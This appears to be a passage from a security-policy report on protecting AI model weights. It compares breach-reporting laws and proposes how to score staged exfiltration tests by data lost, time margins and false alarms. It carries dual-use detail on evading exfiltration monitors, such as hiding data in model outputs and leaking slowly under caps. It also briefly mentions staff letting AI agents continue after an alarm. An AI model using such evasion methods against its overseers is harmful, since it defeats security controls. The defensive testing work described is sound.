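The injury condition makes the two state laws nearly useless as an early warning. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has used the model generally does not have to report it as a theft. That requirement applies only once someone is hurt, when the first deadline for protecting victims has already passed. The EU code is much better in this respect because it also covers unauthorized access to the weights, even if nobody has moved them, and cases where the developer has reasonable grounds for suspicion.

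The time limits would matter even without the injury condition. In the earlier example, the company discovers the theft on day 7 and the thief first uses the model on day 21, so the 14 days of protective work must start on day 7. A report would be due on day 10 under New York's limit, day 12 under the EU's and day 22 under California's. If the company took the full time allowed under any of these limits, work that needed the government's help would start too late.

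New York's wording also prevents a company from delaying the deadline by putting off a formal decision that an incident has occurred. The 72 hours start when the company knows enough to believe that one has.

None of these clocks measures how long a theft went undiscovered. Suppose one company discovers a theft after 5 days and reports it 10 days later, while another discovers one after 300 days and reports it the next day. The second company has a much better reporting time, although its theft went undiscovered for 295 days longer.

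A regulator could calculate the delay if reports included the right dates. The European Commission's code requires the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations, and the chain of events that led to it. California and New York require only "the date" of the incident. If a theft becomes reportable when someone is injured, that could mean the day the weights left or the day of the injury. None of the three explicitly requires the date of discovery, so a regulator would have to ask for it.

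## How should a security test score detection and containment times?

A company can learn how long it would take to notice a real theft by hiring testers to steal a harmless file and timing what happens. It first has to decide which times would count as a failure.

### What existing rules ask for

No government or AI developer appears to have published a rule for how soon a company must detect or stop a staged theft of model weights in a security test, though some may use one privately.

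The SL5 draft requires exfiltration tests but sets no detection time for them. Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's catalogue of security controls, one of which tells organizations to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. For many other controls, the draft fills in the values that NIST leaves blank, but it doesn't set this frequency. It also lists the bandwidth limits as an open question. Leaving out a detection time makes some sense, because the draft relies on a hard cap that is supposed to work without an alarm. Still, a company could satisfy the testing requirement with a test in which nobody noticed the theft.

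A British defence standard, as copied on the website myctrl.tools, requires suppliers to run exfiltration tests at their network boundaries at least every 12 months, through both authorized and covert channels. The requirement doesn't include a time limit for detecting the exfiltration.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives that has not become law, would require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers the security of their weights. An independent auditor would check each year whether they follow it. Under the July text, which one of the sponsors has since revised, an auditor would hold a company to a detection time only if the company's framework contained one. The bill would also license outside organizations to assess the largest developers, and each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and metrics, which could include a timing criterion.

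The White House already has a framework for testing how well AI models can hack, but it does not test how well companies protect those models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reported that the administration had not published the full details of its methods.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses rapidly, but the proposal does not specify how soon they must catch the attackers to pass.

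### Staging the theft

Anyone who wants a scoring rule therefore has to devise one. One reasonable rule is to score each staged theft by how much data has left by the time the leak stops.

The testers need a dummy file as large as the real weights. A 10-gigabyte file might leave the network without triggering any bandwidth alarm, and the testers would learn little about detecting the theft of a terabyte. The company fills the file with random numbers and gives it the same permissions and monitoring as the real weights. Using the real weights would be more realistic, but a mistake in the test could leak them.

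The testers start with control of an inference server, or with the login of an employee who is allowed to read the weights. Including the break-in would mix the unpredictable time it takes with the detection and containment times, which can be measured. Starting inside also makes each run cheaper. The company can test its outer defences separately.

The testers send the data to an outside machine of their own, which counts what arrives. This count is more reliable than the company's traffic records, because the testers may have disabled the software that keeps those records. If the testers hide the file in a model's answers, only the hidden data counts towards the loss.

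Suppose the dummy file is one terabyte, a usable copy is 62.5 gigabytes, and the testers send data at 100 megabits a second, or 0.75 gigabytes a minute. The table shows two made-up runs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Testers reach the file | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Transfer starts | 10:20 | 10:20 |
| Alarm goes off | 10:50 | 11:20 |
| Staff order a block | 11:10 | 11:35 |
| Data stops leaving | 11:25 | 11:50 |
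| Loss at containment | 48.75 GB | 67.5 GB |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The company passes run A because it lost less than a usable copy. It fails run B because the alarm took an hour to go off, and it had lost more than a usable copy by the time staff stopped the leak. Staff responded faster in run B, taking 30 minutes from the alarm to the end of the leak, compared with 35 in run A. A score based on time to contain would therefore wrongly rank run B above run A.

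The intermediate times do not affect the result, but they show what to fix. In run A, staff spent 20 minutes deciding to block the traffic and another 15 doing it. If the company wants to deny access altogether, it failed both runs, because the testers reached the file each time.

### Choosing the threshold

Run B would pass a limit of 10% of the file, because only 6.75% was stolen. But if a thief can rebuild the model from a copy compressed 16-fold, the theft of data equal to 6.25% of the file size may already be a complete loss, so a 10% limit would pass a failed defence.

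Percentages are also awkward because they depend on how the company stores the model. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte at 16 bits per parameter and 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 62.5-gigabyte copy is 6.25% of the first file and 25% of the second. It is better to set the threshold in gigabytes, by multiplying the number of parameters by the fewest bits per parameter at which the model would still be worth stealing.

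Nobody knows that number for a frontier model. If it were 0.58 bits, where a small model in the published tests still kept some of its accuracy, a usable copy of the 500-billion-parameter model would be about 36 gigabytes, and the company would fail run A as well. But a frontier model's most valuable skills might not survive compression to even 1 bit, in which case 62.5 gigabytes is too strict. The company should choose a threshold near the low end, because setting it too high risks losing the model, which is worse than overspending on alarms. If the testers record every loss in gigabytes, the company can rescore old runs whenever compression methods improve.

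The threshold should also account for earlier thefts. A thief who stole 48.75 gigabytes in a real version of run A would need only another 13.75 gigabytes to complete the copy, if the weights had not changed since. A limit of 31 gigabytes per run would allow for one previous theft of the same size.

### Reporting the margin

Testers should record a *time margin* for each run as well as the result. The margin is the time when a usable copy would have been complete minus the time when data stopped leaving. At 0.75 gigabytes a minute, the testers would have had 62.5 gigabytes by 11:43, so the margin is 18 minutes in run A and minus 7 minutes in run B.

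Physical security has a precedent for this. The path-analysis software that the International Training Course used reports "Time Remaining after Interruption", which is the guards' margin, as a secondary measure.

The company should report the margin for every run, since an average can hide a failure. Runs A and B average almost 6 minutes in the company's favour, although it lost a usable copy in one of them. The company should also list the results by route. Ten good runs against an inference server do not make up for a failure at the backup store, because a thief who finds that weakness will use it.

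These margins assume that the thief keeps sending at the same speed. A thief who realizes that staff have noticed may stop hiding and send as fast as possible, much as an intruder at a nuclear plant switches from stealth to speed. When the alarm went off in run A, 22.5 gigabytes had left. If the link could carry 1 gigabit a second, the remaining 40 gigabytes would leave in 5 minutes and 20 seconds, but staff needed 35 minutes to stop the leak. The testers should therefore be free to send faster when they see staff react. If that would disrupt the company's customers too much, the company can instead calculate the margin as if the testers had sped up.

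### How much a few runs can show

A company can pass all ten test runs and still have a poor defence. A defence that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing ten independent runs (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

| Independent runs, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
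| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure in ten runs, the upper limit rises to 39%.

A supplier that did one run every 12 months, the minimum frequency in the British standard, would need ten years to collect ten results. With quarterly exercises like the ones Nevo proposes, ten results would take two and a half years and thirty would take seven and a half. The supplier would probably have replaced much of what it tested by then, so it needs to do several runs in each round of testing.

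The runs also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If one team uses the same method ten times in a week, the ten runs may provide little more evidence than one, because whatever hid the first transfer will probably hide the rest. Varying the route, method and time of day helps. Even then, the failure rate applies only to attackers who resemble the testers, and a state with better tools could do much better than any commercial team.

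Testing detection and response separately is cheaper than testing them together. The company can inject hundreds of short leaks automatically and record how long the alarm takes, then run a dozen drills to time the staff's response. A simulation can pair detection delays with response times at random, much as analysts simulate attacks on nuclear sites. Random pairing assumes that staff react to an obscure alarm as quickly as to an obvious one, so a few complete runs, from leak to containment, are still necessary to check this.

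When there are few test runs, the time left before the deadline in each run provides a little extra evidence. Ten passes with hours to spare are more reassuring than ten with two minutes to spare. But long margins on monitored exits are no evidence about an exit that nobody knew existed.

### Scoring the response to a complete loss

A second kind of exercise can start at the point where staff would fail the first. Testers tell staff that a complete copy has been stolen, and staff then have to find out how it happened, close the route and warn anyone who could limit the harm. The company can time each step against the deadlines that remain, such as the thief's first use of the model.

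The score for meeting deadlines after a loss has to stay separate from the score for stopping thefts. Suppose one company stops none of ten staged thefts but meets every deadline in ten drills that simulate a loss. Another stops nine of the ten thefts but meets its deadlines in only one drill. Averaging the two scores gives both companies 50%, even though the first would lose its model every time.

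Legal reporting limits belong in the second score. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* has the same 72-hour limit as New York's law, but it would apply to unauthorized access to the weights even if nobody was hurt. That makes it a useful target for the drill, although a developer could meet it every time and still have its models stolen.

### A nuclear exercise that timed both kinds of staff

The closest thing to a published trial of timed scoring is a day-long nuclear security exercise at Sandia, described by Erdman, Rowland and colleagues (2023) in *Canada-US Blended Cyber-Physical Security Exercise*. They believe it was the first exercise to fully combine a cyberattack with a mock armed attack. Security staff from Bruce Power, a Canadian nuclear operator, defended a mock site. The attackers tampered with a hand scanner that controlled entry, then with cameras, and finally tried to break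 into an area for receiving nuclear material.

The cyber staff received the first alert at 10:22 and immediately contacted the engineer responsible for the system. They declared an incident at 11:44, after 82 minutes of enquiries and discussion. A thief sending 0.75 gigabytes a minute would have taken 61.5 gigabytes in that time and would have needed another 80 seconds to get a usable copy. The physical security staff had begun treating the problem as an incident about 75 minutes before the cyber staff did. They started extra precautions early, and the defenders stopped the attackers from entering the target area.

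Erdman and colleagues attribute much of the gap to security culture. The physical security staff train constantly to assume a threat is real, and they spoke of "potential unauthorized access to the protected area". The cybersecurity staff kept repeating the alert's wording, "Unusual Account Login", which may have sounded routine to them. An AI company could address this with little effort by writing alerts that include the possible consequence, such as the loss of model weights.

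The exercise is weak evidence that timed scores work. Erdman and colleagues conclude that time-based measures can evaluate such exercises, but they ran only one scenario and call the results anecdotal. They compressed the attack into four to six hours, with a lunch break, and fixed the attackers' actions in advance. Limits like these kept them from properly evaluating how quickly the staff made decisions.

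Its practical lessons are more useful. Several alerts reached the cyber staff between two and seven minutes after the organizers triggered them. An unrecorded delay of that length could change the result of a test with a margin of a few minutes, so the testers should log when staff receive each alarm. Erdman and colleagues also warn that discussion-based exercises are not enough to test how quickly people perform, because they leave out the technology. The cyber staff said they had enough people only for weekday office hours, while the physical staff worked around the clock. Tests run only during office hours would not measure how a company responds at night or on weekends.

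### Leaks that last for months

A thief who takes half a gigabyte a day would need 125 days to get a usable copy, so a day-long exercise cannot show whether a company would notice the theft. To cover this case, testers could run a long test in which they inject leaks of known size into ordinary traffic and measure how long each one goes unnoticed.

Suppose testers run three such leaks for up to a year.

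| Leak per day | Time to a usable copy | Alarm | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 12.5 days | Day 3 | 15 GB |
| 0.5 GB | 125 days | Day 90 | 45 GB |
| 0.05 GB | 3.4 years | None within a year | 18 GB so far |

If staff act promptly, the company passes in the first two cases. The third never raises an alarm, which matters only if the model will still be valuable in 3.4 years. The company learns the most by finding the fastest leak its monitors miss and calculating how long a theft would take at that speed.

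The company can get a result in less than a year by adding leaks to recorded traffic and running months of it through the monitoring software in a few days. This tests the software, but not whether anyone would act on the alarm.

Hidden tests can lead staff to dismiss a real theft as another test, much as OpenAI's staff let its agents carry on in June 2026 after tracing an alarm to a test. Responders should therefore have to stop a leak before they can find out whether it was a test. Someone outside the response team has to know which leaks are tests and keep them out of the data used to train the monitors to recognize normal traffic.

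### Staff who know that a test is coming

People who expect an attack will watch their screens more closely and hesitate less. Bruce Power's staff were "blind" participants, but they had travelled to another country's laboratory for an exercise, so they almost certainly expected something to happen.

To keep staff from knowing when a test will happen, the company can give the testers a period of several months and let them choose the day and hour. A few managers need to know about the test so that they can halt a run that threatens real customers. The company could also announce some runs and not others, and compare the margins. If the alarm takes equally long in both cases, but staff take 10 minutes to respond to announced runs and 50 minutes to respond to unannounced ones, alertness probably explains most of the difference in margins.

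Announced tests are still worth running when they are the only option, because a team that misses the deadline when it knows an attack is coming would almost certainly miss it without warning. Passing an announced test is much weaker evidence that the team would meet the deadline in a surprise attack.

### Thefts that a cap stops without an alarm

A scoring rule based on detection time would fail a company that raised no alarm, even if its hard cap made the theft too slow to succeed. This is a good reason to score the amount of data lost instead. If the cap keeps the loss below a usable copy for as long as the model is worth stealing, the company has protected the model, and the tester should note the missing alarm without failing the company for it.

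A security test usually ends long before a real theft would. Suppose a company caps outgoing data at 1.4 gigabytes a day, and after a five-day test the testers have taken 7 gigabytes without being noticed. It would be wrong to call this a pass, because at that rate they would have a complete compressed copy after about 45 days. The testers should report "no alarm in five days; usable copy on day 45". Readers can then ask whether anything else would catch the thief in the remaining 40 days.

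Testers should also spend most of their effort looking for ways around the cap. If the cap works, sending data through it for a week only confirms what they could have calculated from the cap itself.

### Disconnecting too readily

A team that has to stop leaks within minutes can meet the target by cutting the connection whenever anything looks odd. That team would score very well in a test that contained only thefts, but it might take the service offline every week in ordinary work.

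The test should also include harmless events that resemble a theft, such as an authorized transfer of a large model to another data centre. Suppose a round has ten staged thefts and ten legitimate transfers. A team that stops all twenty gets a perfect score for protection but also interrupts ten pieces of legitimate work. The company should report both the protection score and the number of needless interruptions. It should also report how long each interruption lasted, because protecting the weights may justify ten blocks that staff reverse within two minutes, but not ten outages of half a day.

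The physical staff in the exercise acted fast because they needed less certainty. Erdman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the staff would react to false alarms or what it would cost to stay on alert for months.

Penalties for false alarms can easily become too harsh, though. The cyber staff in the exercise said the consequences of declaring an earlier incident had made them more reluctant to declare another. A company that wants its staff to disconnect quickly should count needless disconnections and use them to improve the alarms, without blaming whoever ordered them.
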